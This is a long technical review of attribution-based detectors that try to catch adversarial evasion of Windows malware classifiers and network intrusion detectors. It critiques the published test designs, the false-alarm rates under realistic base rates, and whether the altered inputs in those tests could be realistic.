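The DOS header is a remnant that keeps Windows programs compatible with an older operating system. The attacks that changed the attributions most also evaded the boosted trees most often, which is encouraging for a second-stage detector. Such a detector didn't need to catch the attacks that barely changed the attributions, since the base classifier still detected those files.

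But the comparison has a built-in bias. For the attack that added sections, Imran and colleagues compared only files that evaded the boosted trees. For the other attacks, they included files that had evaded only MalConv. A successful evasion has to change the classifier's output, and SHAP values add up to the difference between that output and a baseline, so some attributions must change too. The measurements don't show how the altered files compare with benign ones, and a ranking averaged over thousands of files reveals little about any single file.

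Attributions can also change without evasion. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites earlier work in which a neural network's SHAP values and integrated gradients changed although its verdict stayed the same.

Imran and colleagues also measured how much the files' features changed. Among files with added sections, the features of those that evaded the boosted trees had generally changed more from the originals than the features of those that did not. A detector might therefore find the same attacks from the feature vector without computing attributions.

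The newer EMBER features could change these results. Joyce and colleagues added every entry in the DOS header as a feature, along with more fields from the other headers, so edits that hardly affected the old features can now have their own attributions. The new features also include details of a program's digital signature and errors in parsing the file, which may reveal clumsy alterations.

Attributions for raw bytes can show where an attack is likely to fail. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes attacks on 1,000 malicious files that another MalConv model detected. Gradient times input placed 86% of the total attribution in the body of the file and 0.8% in the DOS header. As those figures would suggest, an attack on the header evaded the model only 0.1% of the time. Appending random bytes never worked, but appending 10 kilobytes chosen with the model's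 gradients worked 16.8% of the time. The first 4 kilobytes alone were enough to classify files as well as the whole file did, with an AUC of 0.999997, so the body's large share of the attribution doesn't mean that it contains information unavailable elsewhere.

The same kind of header attack produced 6,115 files that evaded Imran and colleagues' MalConv model. Because results can differ this much between networks of the same type, a detector needs to be tested with the base classifier it will protect.

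### What a fair test would need

Košťál and Jureček's 2026 data set could supply many of the altered Windows files, but only some of them are evasive inputs. The files to use are the 18,441 that a classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 data detected before alteration but missed afterwards. The reported evasion rate of 98.35% is their share of the 18,750 source files originally detected, not of all 44,347 altered files. Another 3,001 files, which the classifier had originally missed, became detectable only after the generators changed them. A second collection, labelled by malware type, offers another 23,239 evasions from 25,204 detected files.

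The base classifier should also detect malware well. The 2018 classifier detected only 42.1% of the source files in the first collection, while the EMBER2024 classifier detected 97.6%. The generators had relatively little success against the newer classifier, so a second-stage detector that catches evasions of the old one may face different, more heavily altered files when it protects the new one. The attacks therefore need to target the classifier in use.

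One generator, Pesidious, made 47.5% of the altered files in the first collection, and two configurations of another, MalwareTotal, made 28.7%. A single detection rate would mostly reflect these two generators, so a test should report a rate for each generator and leave some generators out of the detector's training. Because several generators make the same kinds of change, such as adding sections or imports, a stricter test would leave a whole kind of change out of training, for example by training on files with added sections and testing on packed ones.

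The data set also favours strong disguises. Where several generators altered the same file, Košťál and Jureček generally kept the version with the lowest EMBER score, preferring files that had grown by no more than half. An attacker may prefer a smaller change. MAB-Malware, one of the generators, removes unnecessary changes once a file evades the classifier, so its output would be a useful contrast. Detectors should be tested on both strong disguises and minimal changes because, as with images, a detector may recognise one kind and miss the other.

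The altered files must still work. Košťál and Jureček chose generators meant to preserve a program's behaviour but did not run the altered files to check. They found that Pesidious sometimes returned the same file for different inputs, or returned its input unchanged, and they replaced those files. Imran and colleagues tested ten files from each of their attacks in a sandbox, and all ran correctly. A test of a detector would need to check more files this way, and also check that each program still does its original damage.

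If every altered file is packed and no clean one is, a detector can score well just by recognising packing. The clean set should include benign programs with the same kinds of change, and malware that the base classifier missed without any disguise. It should also come from the same period as the altered files. Imran and colleagues collected their malware from 2021 to 2023 but their benign files from 2017 and 2018, so a detector trained on such data could use a file's age to separate the two.

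A further test should include some evasive files in the training data. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware with benign labels to a classifier's training set. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. They tested the base classifier, but a one-class detector that learns from supposedly clean files could be weakened in a similar way.

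Tests should also let the attacker try to evade both stages at once. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a malware classifier together with a drift detector, a second model that looks for malware unlike the training data. They found that attacks on the classifier work differently against the drift detector. Success or failure against one stage therefore doesn't reliably predict how the pair will perform.

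For Android, *DeepTrust* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition whose format would suit such a test. Detectors had to handle feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks and newer apps while wrongly flagging at most 1% of benign apps. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which transplants code from benign apps into malware, would be a suitable problem-space attack, especially the version that keeps adding code until the malware's score is typical of a benign app.

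## What has been shown on network traffic?

Researchers have tested attribution-based detectors on network traffic, and those that use SHAP caught between 71% and 100% of the inputs they should have caught. These rates are hard to compare because each detector checks new signatures against a different reference. The reference may be the signatures of normal traffic, the signatures of undisguised attacks, or the signature of the same flow before the attacker altered it. The last of these would never be available to a detector in real use.

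*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Using Explainable AI* (2021) describes an early design with a support vector machine as the base classifier. In a preparatory phase, the researchers train the classifier and use LIME to explain how it classifies normal records. In the detection phase, they look for signs of an attack by analysing the explanations of new classifications in light of the earlier ones.

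Normal records are a sensible reference because an evasive input is one that the classifier labels normal. A disguised attack may get that label for different reasons than ordinary traffic does, and the explanation might show this. One drawback is that LIME fits its linear formula to randomly altered copies of a record, so the reference explanations vary somewhat even when the traffic doesn't.

### Five features from a mobile network

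In *Robust Intrusion Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Güvenç Paltun, Fuladi and El Malki (2025) defended a detector of signalling storms, in which phones send a base station so many connection messages that it can no longer serve anyone. They staged one on an experimental 5G network with a single modified phone, which sent about 132 messages a second without completing the connections it requested. This blocked the base station within about 157 milliseconds.

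The base classifier is an autoencoder trained to rebuild normal traffic from five features of the connection messages. It labels an input an attack if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. The simulated attacker alters the five features with the basic iterative method so that the classifier labels the storm normal.

For the second stage, Güvenç Paltun and colleagues computed SHAP values for the training data and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ for each feature. A new input counts as normal only if the SHAP value S of every feature j lies within a set range:

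μⱼ − λσⱼ ≤ Sⱼ ≤ μⱼ + λσⱼ

A single value outside its range raises an alarm. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues give λ = 2 as an example, since about 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the mean. The attributions take little computation because five features have only 32 subsets, few enough to compute even exact Shapley values.

The rule flags more than 5% of clean inputs, however, because an input has to pass five checks. If the SHAP values were independent, clean inputs would pass all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the rule would flag 23% of them. If the values always moved together, it would flag 5%. The false alarm rate rises with the number of features. For a flow with 39 independent features, the same rule would flag 86% of clean inputs, so the defender would need a much larger λ.

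The experiment seems to have used a variant of this rule that smooths the estimate of the training distribution and sets a threshold on an input's distance from normal behaviour. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the samples and measures how much worse the model does. They published rates but no counts. The counts in the next table are reconstructed from those rates, assuming a test set of 189 inputs, of which 45 were altered attacks that the base classifier had missed. A set two or three times as large, with the same proportions, would fit the rates equally well.

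| Attributions | Published recall | Published precision | Caught, of 45 | False alarms, of 144 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.0000 | 0.7627 | 45 | 14 | 9.7% |
| LIME | 0.6667 | 0.6383 | 30 | 17 | 11.8% |
| Permutation importance | 0.4667 | 0.6364 | 21 | 12 | 8.3% |

SHAP did best by a wide margin, though permutation importance was at a disadvantage because it normally rates a feature for a whole data set rather than for one input. The samples were also small. Catching 45 out of 45 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 92%, and 14 alarms among 144 inputs are consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 5% to 16%. Even a 5% rate would produce a great many false alarms on a busy network.

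It is also unclear where the 144 inputs without an attack came from. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues write that the experiments had one malicious phone and no benign ones, yet the autoencoder needs normal traffic to learn from. A storm can also occur without an attack, for instance when many phones try to reconnect at once. A test without ordinary phones can't show whether a crowded but harmless network would have unusual SHAP values too.

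### An autoencoder for 39 attributions

Sharma and colleagues report similarly high detection rates on a much larger test set. They used CIC-IoT2023, which contains traffic from 105 real devices in a laboratory and includes 33 kinds of attack. They merged 15 of its files, put all the attacks into one malicious class and trained a neural network to separate them from benign traffic. The simulated attacker has full knowledge of this neural network.

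Sharma and colleagues gave each flow a signature of 39 SHAP values, which DeepExplainer computed using a background set from the clean training data. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct clean signatures and flagged a flow if its reconstruction error exceeded 0.02, a threshold based on the 99th percentile of errors on clean validation data. They tested the detector on 10,000 clean inputs and on 10,000 altered ones for each of three attacks.

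| | SHAP autoencoder | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs flagged | 45 | 265 |
| Missed, fast gradient sign method | 52 | 1,023 |
| Missed, PGD | 0 | 790 |
| Missed, DeepFool | 96 | 3,351 |

A threshold at the 99th percentile should flag about 100 of 10,000 clean inputs, but this one flagged only 45. Rounding the threshold to 0.02 or using a small validation set could explain the difference.

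Sharma and colleagues describe the comparison model as adversarially trained, meaning that it learned from inputs altered with the fast gradient sign method. But they also write that both models trained only on clean data, which makes the comparison model hard to interpret. Either way, the comparison doesn't include a simple check on the features themselves.

#### What counts as clean?

A larger uncertainty is whether the 10,000 clean inputs include any benign traffic. Sharma and colleagues never say that they do. In their method section, they describe the detector's input as attributions for "the malicious samples (i.e., class 1)", and their formula keeps only flows whose true label is malicious.

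A more favourable reading is that "class 1" refers to the attributions for the malicious class, computed for every flow, since SHAP software can return a separate set for each class. The clean inputs could then include an unknown proportion of benign flows, and the false-alarm rate of 0.45% would be an average over malicious and benign flows.

If the formula means what it says, the result is much weaker. SHAP values add up to the classifier's output minus its average output on the background set. Suppose that average is 0.5:

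| Flow | Classifier's output | Sum of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised attack | 0.99 | +0.49 |
| Disguised attack | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Ordinary benign flow | 0.02 | −0.48 |

If an autoencoder were trained only on undisguised attacks, its training data would contain only signatures with large positive sums. It could flag the disguised attack simply because the verdict had changed, and the benign flow would differ at least as much from the training data. The 45 false alarms would then all be undisguised attacks, most of which the base classifier presumably catches anyway. The false-alarm rate on benign flows, which make up most of the traffic on an ordinary network, could be close to 100%.

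One further test would settle the matter by counting alarms separately for ordinary and disguised flows that the base classifier labels benign.

#### How strong were the attacks?

The tests also don't show how many of the altered flows were evasive inputs. Sharma and colleagues report an "attack success rate" of 0.96% for DeepFool, but this is the share of altered flows that the second stage missed, and it doesn't measure how many had fooled the base classifier. They define a successful attack as any change of verdict, which would also include a benign flow pushed into the malicious class.

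They also don't give ε, the size of the changes that the fast gradient sign method and PGD made. Larger changes are easier to detect, so a detection rate means little without ε. The meaning of ε also depends on how the features are scaled. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, which measures changes on a logarithmic scale, an ε of 0.05 multiplies a typical feature by about 1.2, while an ε of 0.5 multiplies it by about 5. An attacker can easily make a flow last slightly longer, but making it last five times as long might ruin the attack.

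Sharma and colleagues' table of attributions gives some idea of what the detector responded to. They seem to have scaled the values so that the largest, for a feature called Number, is always 1. The next table shows the four features whose attributions grew more than a hundredfold under PGD.

| Feature | Clean inputs | After PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Time between packets | 0.0011 | 0.2682 |
| Telnet | 0.0002 | 0.1774 |
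| IGMP | 0.0002 | 0.0748 |
| IRC | 0.0001 | 0.0719 |

An attacker can change the time between packets. The other three features indicate which protocol the traffic uses, such as Telnet, and an attacker can't change that by a small amount. These three features contributed almost nothing on clean inputs, so any contribution from them stands out. The autoencoder may have detected PGD so reliably partly because PGD changed features that a real attacker would not have changed.

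The same table appears to contain a copying error. The columns for the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool are identical in all 39 rows. The two attacks work quite differently, so they are unlikely to produce the same attributions. The detector missed 52 flows under one attack and 96 under the other, which suggests that the underlying data were distinct. But at least one column is probably wrong, and the paper doesn't indicate which.

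#### One data set is not enough

A detector can do very well on one test set and fail on the next, as Nguyen, Do Hoang and colleagues (2023) show in *An interpretable approach for trustworthy intrusion detection systems against evasion samples*. They used SHAP to choose the most important features and to explain the detector's predictions, but they trained the detector, a neural network, on the values of those features rather than on their attributions.

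Their set-up is closer to real use than Sharma and colleagues' in two respects. The detector examines only flows that the base classifier has labelled safe, and an altered flow counts as evasive only if its label changed from attack to normal. On held-out data from the same dataset as its training examples, the detector was 99.46% accurate, with a recall of 99.16%.

Nguyen and colleagues then built a second test set from the official test portion of the same public collection, NSL-KDD, and recall fell to 2.37%. Judging by the published rates, the detector flagged about 32 of 1,348 evasive flows and 140 of 2,895 normal ones, so a normal flow was about twice as likely to raise an alarm as an evasive one.

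Nguyen and colleagues blame a poor choice of features and training samples. Another possible cause is that they created extra evasive examples by blending existing ones before splitting the data, which could have put near-copies of training examples in the first test set and made it too easy. Sharma and colleagues' detector may not have this weakness, but they tested it on only one collection, so its performance on traffic from another network is unknown.

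### Comparing a flow with its own original

In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) instead measured how far an attack moves a flow's attributions.

Their data set, TON_IoT, has normal traffic and nine kinds of attack. The base classifiers are two neural networks designed for sequences, an LSTM and a GRU, which read groups of five consecutive flows and classify the last flow in each group. Both were about 96% accurate on clean data. This figure may be too high because neighbouring groups share four of their five flows, and a random split put some neighbours in the training set and others in the test set.

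The main attack was the fast gradient sign method with an ε of 0.1, which moves each numerical feature by a tenth of its standard deviation. It reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 61% and the GRU's to 51%. PGD with the same ε reduced the two accuracies to 33% and 35%, respectively.

Let x be an original input, x′ the altered version, and φᵢ the SHAP value of feature i. Maseno and colleagues define the drift as the average change over all F features:

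D = (1/F) × Σ |φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′)|

The detector also computes an overlap, the share of the k most important features that stay the same. It flags an input if the drift is above one threshold or the overlap is below another. A second version replaces this rule with a logistic regression on six measurements, including the average drift, the largest single change and the overlap.

Neither version could work on a live network, because computing the drift requires φᵢ(x) and the detector receives only x′, never the original x. Maseno and colleagues present the drift as a practical monitoring signal and do not mention this problem among the study's limitations. A defender could replace φᵢ(x) with the average signature of normal traffic, but normal flows differ a good deal from one another, so the drift would be much noisier. This would also be a new detector, closer to Güvenç Paltun and colleagues',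 and the published figures would not apply to it.

#### What did the test measure?

Maseno and colleagues ran a small test with KernelSHAP, which was too slow for more than 100 pairs of original and altered inputs, and a larger one with the faster GradientExplainer.

| Base classifier | Rule, 100 pairs | Logistic regression, 100 pairs | Rule, 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | AUC 0.815 | AUC 0.884 | AUC 0.705 |
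| GRU | AUC 0.752 | AUC 0.871 | AUC 0.732 |

The AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88 are the least certain. A logistic regression with six inputs can overfit 100 examples, and Maseno and colleagues do not say whether they tested it on held-out pairs. They did not run the regression in the larger test. The rule did worse there than in the small test for both networks, though the change of SHAP method may have contributed.

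The labels are a more serious problem. All 100 inputs in the small test had been through the attack. An input counted as adversarial if the attack had changed the classifier's prediction and as non-adversarial if it had not, so the negatives were failed attacks rather than clean inputs.

The larger test seems to have used the same labels. The published rates imply that 738 of its 2,000 inputs (36.9%) counted as adversarial for the LSTM and 945 (47.3%) for the GRU. An equal mix of clean and altered inputs would have given 1,000 for each model. The shares are close to the percentages of all test inputs for which the attack changed the prediction, which were 37.4% for the LSTM and 47.0% for the GRU.

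If so, the test measured whether a change in the attributions shows that an attack has changed the prediction, not whether a detector can tell altered flows from clean ones. Anyone who has both versions of a flow can check whether the prediction changed by running the classifier on each, without using attributions.

In the larger test, the rule flagged 72% of the successful attacks on the LSTM and 71% of those on the GRU. It also flagged 15.5% and 13.9% of the negatives, respectively. If the negatives were failed attacks, these last two figures don't measure the false-alarm rate on clean traffic. A clean flow compared with itself would have zero drift, apart from any randomness in the SHAP calculation, and would never raise an alarm.

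With ten classes, an attack may also change a prediction without evading detection, by turning one kind of malicious traffic into another or making normal traffic look malicious. Under the main attack, the LSTM still recognised 85% of normal inputs and the GRU 71%, so a substantial share of the changed predictions were normal flows misclassified as attacks. Maseno and colleagues' figures for the individual classes are also inconsistent. For example, the text gives the GRU an F1 score of 0.67 on the backdoor class, but the table gives 0.00.

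#### Attributions move even when attacks fail

The rule did only moderately well because a single threshold on drift can't separate successful attacks from the negatives. Successful attacks formed a fairly narrow cluster in the middle of the range, while the negatives were more spread out and included both lower and higher values. Some failed attacks therefore moved the attributions further than successful ones did.

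Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, observed something similar with decision trees. One of their attacks, ZOO, estimates the slope of the model's output by making small changes to each feature. Most small changes don't affect a tree's output, so against boosted trees the estimates were close to zero and the attack did little more than add random noise. On a set of phishing web addresses, the model's accuracy averaged 98.0% across all attack strengths, compared with 98.1% without an attack.

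The SHAP values moved anyway. Rajhans and Khawarev summarise this drift in an index that would be 0.5 if the drift grew steadily with the strength of the attack. Across their data sets, the index for boosted trees was only about 0.06 to 0.16, so the drift was already near its maximum at the weakest settings. The index compares a model's drift only with its own maximum, so it doesn't show whether the drift was large. Still, the results suggest that near-random changes can shift attributions without affecting the verdict. A detector that reacts to drift would need to tolerate such shifts, since ordinary flows of the same kind also differ slightly in timing and size.

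### Flows that could not exist

Sharma, Maseno, Güvenç Paltun and their colleagues all used feature-space attacks, and none of them describes checking whether real packets could produce the altered feature values.

Besides the rules on TCP flags and on the order of minimum, average and maximum, El-Mahmoud and colleagues list rules on allowed values and on derived features. A duration can't be negative, for example, and a flow has exactly one transport protocol. A feature for the range of packet sizes must equal the maximum minus the minimum.

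The fast gradient sign method can break all of them in one step. Suppose the data have a yes/no feature for each protocol, so a TCP flow has a 1 for TCP and a 0 for UDP. With an ε of 0.2, the attack may change these to 0.8 and 0.2, which describes a flow that is mostly TCP and partly UDP. Nguyen and colleagues call such values "illogical" and kept these features fixed in their own attacks.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often this happens. They ran seven attacks on malicious flows from NSL-KDD and discarded the results that broke the rules. For example, each flow had to have one protocol and a service that runs over it, such as SSH over TCP. Their filter was lenient in that it rounded yes/no features to 0 or 1 before checking them.

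Up to 80.3% of the altered flows were still invalid, depending on the attack. Grini and colleagues single out the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the basic iterative method as poorly suited to traffic, because they tend to change every feature. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes very small changes, produced the fewest invalid flows. When the target was a convolutional network, the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the basic iterative method and DeepFool produced no valid flows.

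Sharma and colleagues used only attacks from those four, and Güvenç Paltun and colleagues' table is based on one of them. The convolutional network and the data were different, so the result doesn't prove that their altered flows were invalid too. Grini and colleagues' simpler network, for instance, yielded a higher share of valid flows. But the result does make it important to check whether the altered flows were valid when a detector has been tested only on these attacks.

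Each of the three detectors also has its own problem with realism. In Güvenç Paltun and colleagues' data, one of the five features falls whenever phones send fewer of the messages that complete a connection. An attack that changes each feature's value separately can break this link. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the attributions suggest that the attacks changed the protocol features.

Maseno and colleagues represent each category, such as a protocol, by a whole number, so their attack can produce a value between two protocols. They also arrange flows in overlapping groups of five, so most flows belong to five groups, and the attack alters each group separately. It may lengthen a flow in one group and shorten the same flow in the next, but a real attacker can send only one version. The attack also changes all five flows in a group at once, although the first four may already have crossed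 the network when the attacker sends the last.

Impossible values probably inflate the measured detection rates, as with fractional permissions in Android apps. The base classifier was not trained on any flow that is 80% TCP, so its attributions for such a flow may be unlike those for any real flow.

Correcting the altered flows so that they obey the rules makes attacks less successful but doesn't stop them. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did this after attacking a neural network with an ε of 0.1, on features scaled from 0 to 1.

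| Attack | Success rate before repair | Success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 63.7% | 51.5% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 58.8% |

After the repairs, more than half of the altered flows still fooled the classifier. An attack that followed the rules from the start might do better, because the repairs undo some of the changes that made the attack work. The SHAP signatures also still changed considerably after the repairs, so the signal that these detectors rely on doesn't come only from broken rules. Nobody has yet run the detectors on repaired flows to see how much of that signal remains.

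A flow can satisfy the rules and still not be real. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between a vector that satisfies the rules, one that also resembles the traffic in a reference data set, and one for which somebody can produce the packets. A flow might have a plausible duration, packet count and average packet size and still be useless to an attacker, because no version of the attack has that combination of values. Nassiri therefore treats the success of unconstrained attacks on traffic features as a weakness of the model, not as evidence that an attacker could send such traffic (*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026).

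In a convincing test of a detector, researchers would change the timing, size or number of the packets that an attacker controls, check that the attack still does its damage, and then compute the features, the verdict and the signature from the modified packets.

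## How many harmless but unusual inputs would be flagged?

None of the published tests on network traffic measured how many benign outliers an attribution-based detector would flag. Even the lowest overall false-alarm rate in those tests, 0.45%, would produce 45,000 false alarms a day on a network with 10 million clean flows a day. The rate is probably higher for benign outliers than for ordinary inputs, because the detector responds to departures from the norm whether or not an attacker caused them.

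### Harmless apps that share malware's features

Parental-control apps often track a child's location and monitor messages and call logs, as *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) notes. Stalkerware, which people install to spy on a partner or someone else, does the same. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) lists companies' apps for tracking vehicles, employees and stolen phones as other legitimate look-alikes, and identifies consent as the critical difference. None of the strings that Drebin collects from an app shows whether the person being monitored consented.

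Suppose a stalkerware author disguises an app until its feature vector exactly matches that of a parental-control app. The base classifier then gives both apps the same score, the attribution method gives both the same signature, and the second-stage detector has to flag both or neither. KernelSHAP samples at random, so it could give them slightly different signatures, but the difference would not indicate which app is malicious. If 500 phones have the harmless app and five have the disguised one, flagging both gives a precision of about 1%.

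Even the correct label can be uncertain, because the same file can be a benign outlier on one phone and malware on another. According to *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), many parental-control apps from outside the official store work as covert surveillance tools. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* notes that some stalkerware makers have advertised their products, or some of their functions, as parental control.

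Exact matches are probably rare, but a harmless input can cause a false alarm without one:

- Some publishers pack commercial software to deter copying. Packing hides the program's imports and strings, just as it does in malware.
- A new release may contain names, imports or header values that were absent from the training data.
- A rare device may use a protocol that hardly any other device on the network uses.
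- A nightly backup sends far more data than it receives, as does an attacker who is stealing files.

The backup could even produce the large opposing contributions that are supposed to reveal disguised malware, as in the worked linear example. This would happen if its outgoing volume pushed the score strongly towards "malicious" and its regular timing pushed it strongly towards "benign".

An app can also be an outlier because of where it comes from. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes an experiment with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. A classifier trained on Drebin's features detected 96.4% of the malware. When the researchers used malware from Google Play instead, the detection rate fell to 84.6%. The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that best indicated a benign app, so the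 classifier had partly learned to recognise the store.

The researchers found a similar bias in the original Drebin data. A harmless app from another store may lack that address, which is one of the strongest contributions to a benign classification. A second-stage detector trained mainly on Google Play apps could therefore flag the app's signature as unusual even though nobody has disguised the app.

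### From a false-alarm rate to a day's alarms

Suppose 100 evasive flows are hidden among the 10 million clean ones. With Sharma and colleagues' rates, the detector would catch about 99 of the evasive flows and raise 45,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.2%. The next table shows what other false-alarm rates would mean, assuming the detector still catches 99 evasive flows.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
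|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.45% | 45,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |

To produce only one false alarm per hit, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%, roughly 450 times lower than the published rate. Assuming 99 hits is also optimistic, because a detector with a stricter threshold usually catches fewer attacks, sometimes far fewer, as with Yang and colleagues' image detector.

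Sharma and colleagues' test was too small to confirm such a low rate. With 45 alarms among 10,000 clean inputs, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.33% to 0.60%, or 33,000 to 60,000 alarms a day. Even with no alarms, the true rate could have been as high as 0.03%, or 3,000 alarms a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a detector would have to process about 300,000 clean flows without an alarm.

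In a 2000 paper, Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection needs a very low false-alarm rate because attacks are so rare. Erbacher (2022) revisits that paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and writes that none of the data-mining detectors of that time proved viable, because they couldn't get below a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues' detector doesn't get below that rate either.

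The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector by its false-alarm rate alone, ignoring how rare attacks are. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes researchers making this mistake with a detector for malicious commands. They ran it to look for false alarms, found far more than they had expected, and only later recognised the base rate as the cause.

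Precision would be higher for files, because malware makes up a larger share of them. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* cites a ratio of one malicious file to 55 benign ones as close to that in data from companies' computers. In a week's batch of 45,000 files, that would be about 800 malicious files and 44,200 benign ones. If a tenth of the malware were evasive, a detector with Sharma and colleagues' rates would raise about 200 false alarms and 80 correct ones, a precision of nearly 30%. However, nobody has measured those rates on Windows files, and precision would be much lower at a company with few evasive files.

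### Checking many features at once

Güvenç Paltun and colleagues' rule raises an alarm if any one feature's SHAP value leaves its usual 95% range. With d independent features, it flags a share of clean inputs equal to

1 − 0.95ᵈ

which is 23% for 5 features and 86% for 39.

The defender can correct for this by widening the ranges. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at α, each of the d features may flag only a share 1 − (1 − α)^(1/d) of harmless inputs. If the SHAP values follow a normal distribution, the limits in standard deviations from the mean are as follows.

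| Overall false-alarm rate | 1 feature | 5 features | 39 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.45% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.001% | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

If SHAP values are normally distributed, a corrected limit of 5.2 standard deviations is enough even for 39 features and a very low false-alarm rate. Real SHAP values need not follow that distribution. Suppose one flow in a thousand uses Telnet, an old protocol for remote access, and the Telnet feature has an attribution of 0.3 in those flows and 0 in all others. The mean is then 0.0003 and the standard deviation about 0.0095, so every harmless Telnet flow lies almost 32 standard deviations from the mean. On the network with 10 million flows, this feature alone would cause 10,000 false alarms a day at any limit in the table.

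The defender could instead set each limit from observed clean flows. For an overall rate of 0.001%, each of the 39 features may flag only about one flow in four million. Setting each limit so that ten observed flows exceed it would take 39 million flows, or about four days of traffic. Those four days would also contain about 390 evasive flows. If these all had extreme values on the same feature, that feature's limit would be so high that only about ten of them exceeded it.

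The features are also correlated, so the uncorrected rule would flag fewer clean inputs than the formula predicts. Sharma and colleagues' 39 features include both the standard deviation and the variance of packet sizes, and two measurements each for several TCP flags. If the attributions moved together in ten independent groups, the 95% rule would flag 40% of clean inputs instead of 86%. The corrected limits would still keep the false-alarm rate below the target, but they would be wider than necessary and would miss some attacks.

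A simpler solution is a single threshold for all features. For each clean flow, the defender finds the largest deviation on any feature, measured in that feature's standard deviations, and uses these maxima to set the threshold. The maxima already reflect the correlations between features, so the defender doesn't need to correct for them separately. To observe ten flows above a threshold that flags 0.001% of clean flows, the defender would need a million clean flows instead of 39 million. An autoencoder such as Sharma and colleagues' has the same advantage because it reduces the signature to one reconstruction error.

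A single threshold controls how many clean inputs are flagged, but not which ones. Suppose 99% of clean flows are ordinary and 0.1% of those are flagged. If 0.45% of all clean flows are flagged, then about 35% of the unusual ones must be. Someone whose rare device produces those unusual flows would find the detector close to useless, even though the published rate of 0.45% looks low.

### How much attributions vary without an attack

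Samples of one malware family are variants of the same program, so their attributions might be alike. Daoudi and colleagues checked this with their reconstruction of Drebin. For each malicious app, they recorded the five features that pushed most strongly towards "malicious", then counted the different features across each family's lists. If every app in a family had the same list, the count would be five.

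| Family | Apps | Different features in their top fives |
|---|---|---|
| DroidKungFu | 142 | 48 |
| Plankton | 118 | 32 |
| FakeInstaller | 98 | 48 |
| BaseBridge | 48 | 30 |
| BatteryDoctor | 30 | 9 |

These counts exaggerate the variation somewhat, because a few odd apps can add many features. For example, most BaseBridge apps had similar lists, although the family's total was 30. But the lists for FakeInstaller apps often overlapped little. The number of features with positive weights also varied widely, from four in some malicious apps to more than a hundred in others.

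The cause is that the apps contain different strings, not the attribution method, since Drebin's attributions are fixed weights. Whole feature vectors were still more alike within a family than between families, so lists of five features probably make the apps look less similar than they are. Daoudi and colleagues studied only malware in this experiment. Benign apps come from many unrelated developers and do many different things, so their signatures probably vary more.

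Network attacks show similar variation. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports that SHAP values fluctuated significantly between samples of the same attack class in all three of its data sets, ranging from 0 to 8.28 in one of them. But the number of bytes had a constant SHAP value in one kind of flood attack.

The same study found much more consistent explanations with VoTE-XAI, a logic-based method that looks for minimal sets of features sufficient to produce the verdict. The features it identified as critical appeared in nearly every explanation for a given attack class. A detector built on these sets might need to tolerate less natural variation, though the sets don't show how much each feature contributed. The study didn't test either method on evasive inputs.

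Clean inputs also change over time. The Windows triage paper cites an Android classifier whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months as the apps changed. Even a small shift in the signatures can cause many more false alarms. If suspicion scores follow a normal distribution and their average rises by half a standard deviation, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% becomes 0.48%. The example network would then have 48,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

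How far attributions drift on Windows files is still unknown. The triage paper describes a planned evaluation but has no results yet. The evaluation would compare each week's files with a fixed reference period, using statistical tests on the features, the classifier's scores and, optionally, the attributions. An alarm would flag the whole week for a model review. The evaluation would also test whether explanations become less stable between the first and last test weeks. The EMBER2024 paper suggests that the dataset's features resist small changes over time, so the drift may be modest over a few months.

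Retraining the base classifier also changes the signatures, and one of the plan's comparison models is retrained every four weeks. A defender on that schedule would need to recompute the clean signatures and reset the thresholds 13 times a year. This is practical with boosted trees, since a million flows would take about five minutes at Tolay's measured speed.

### Which clean inputs the tests used

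Sharma and colleagues' 10,000 clean inputs came from the same 15 files as the training data, so they came from the same laboratory and included no traffic from newly installed kinds of device. They may not have included any benign traffic.

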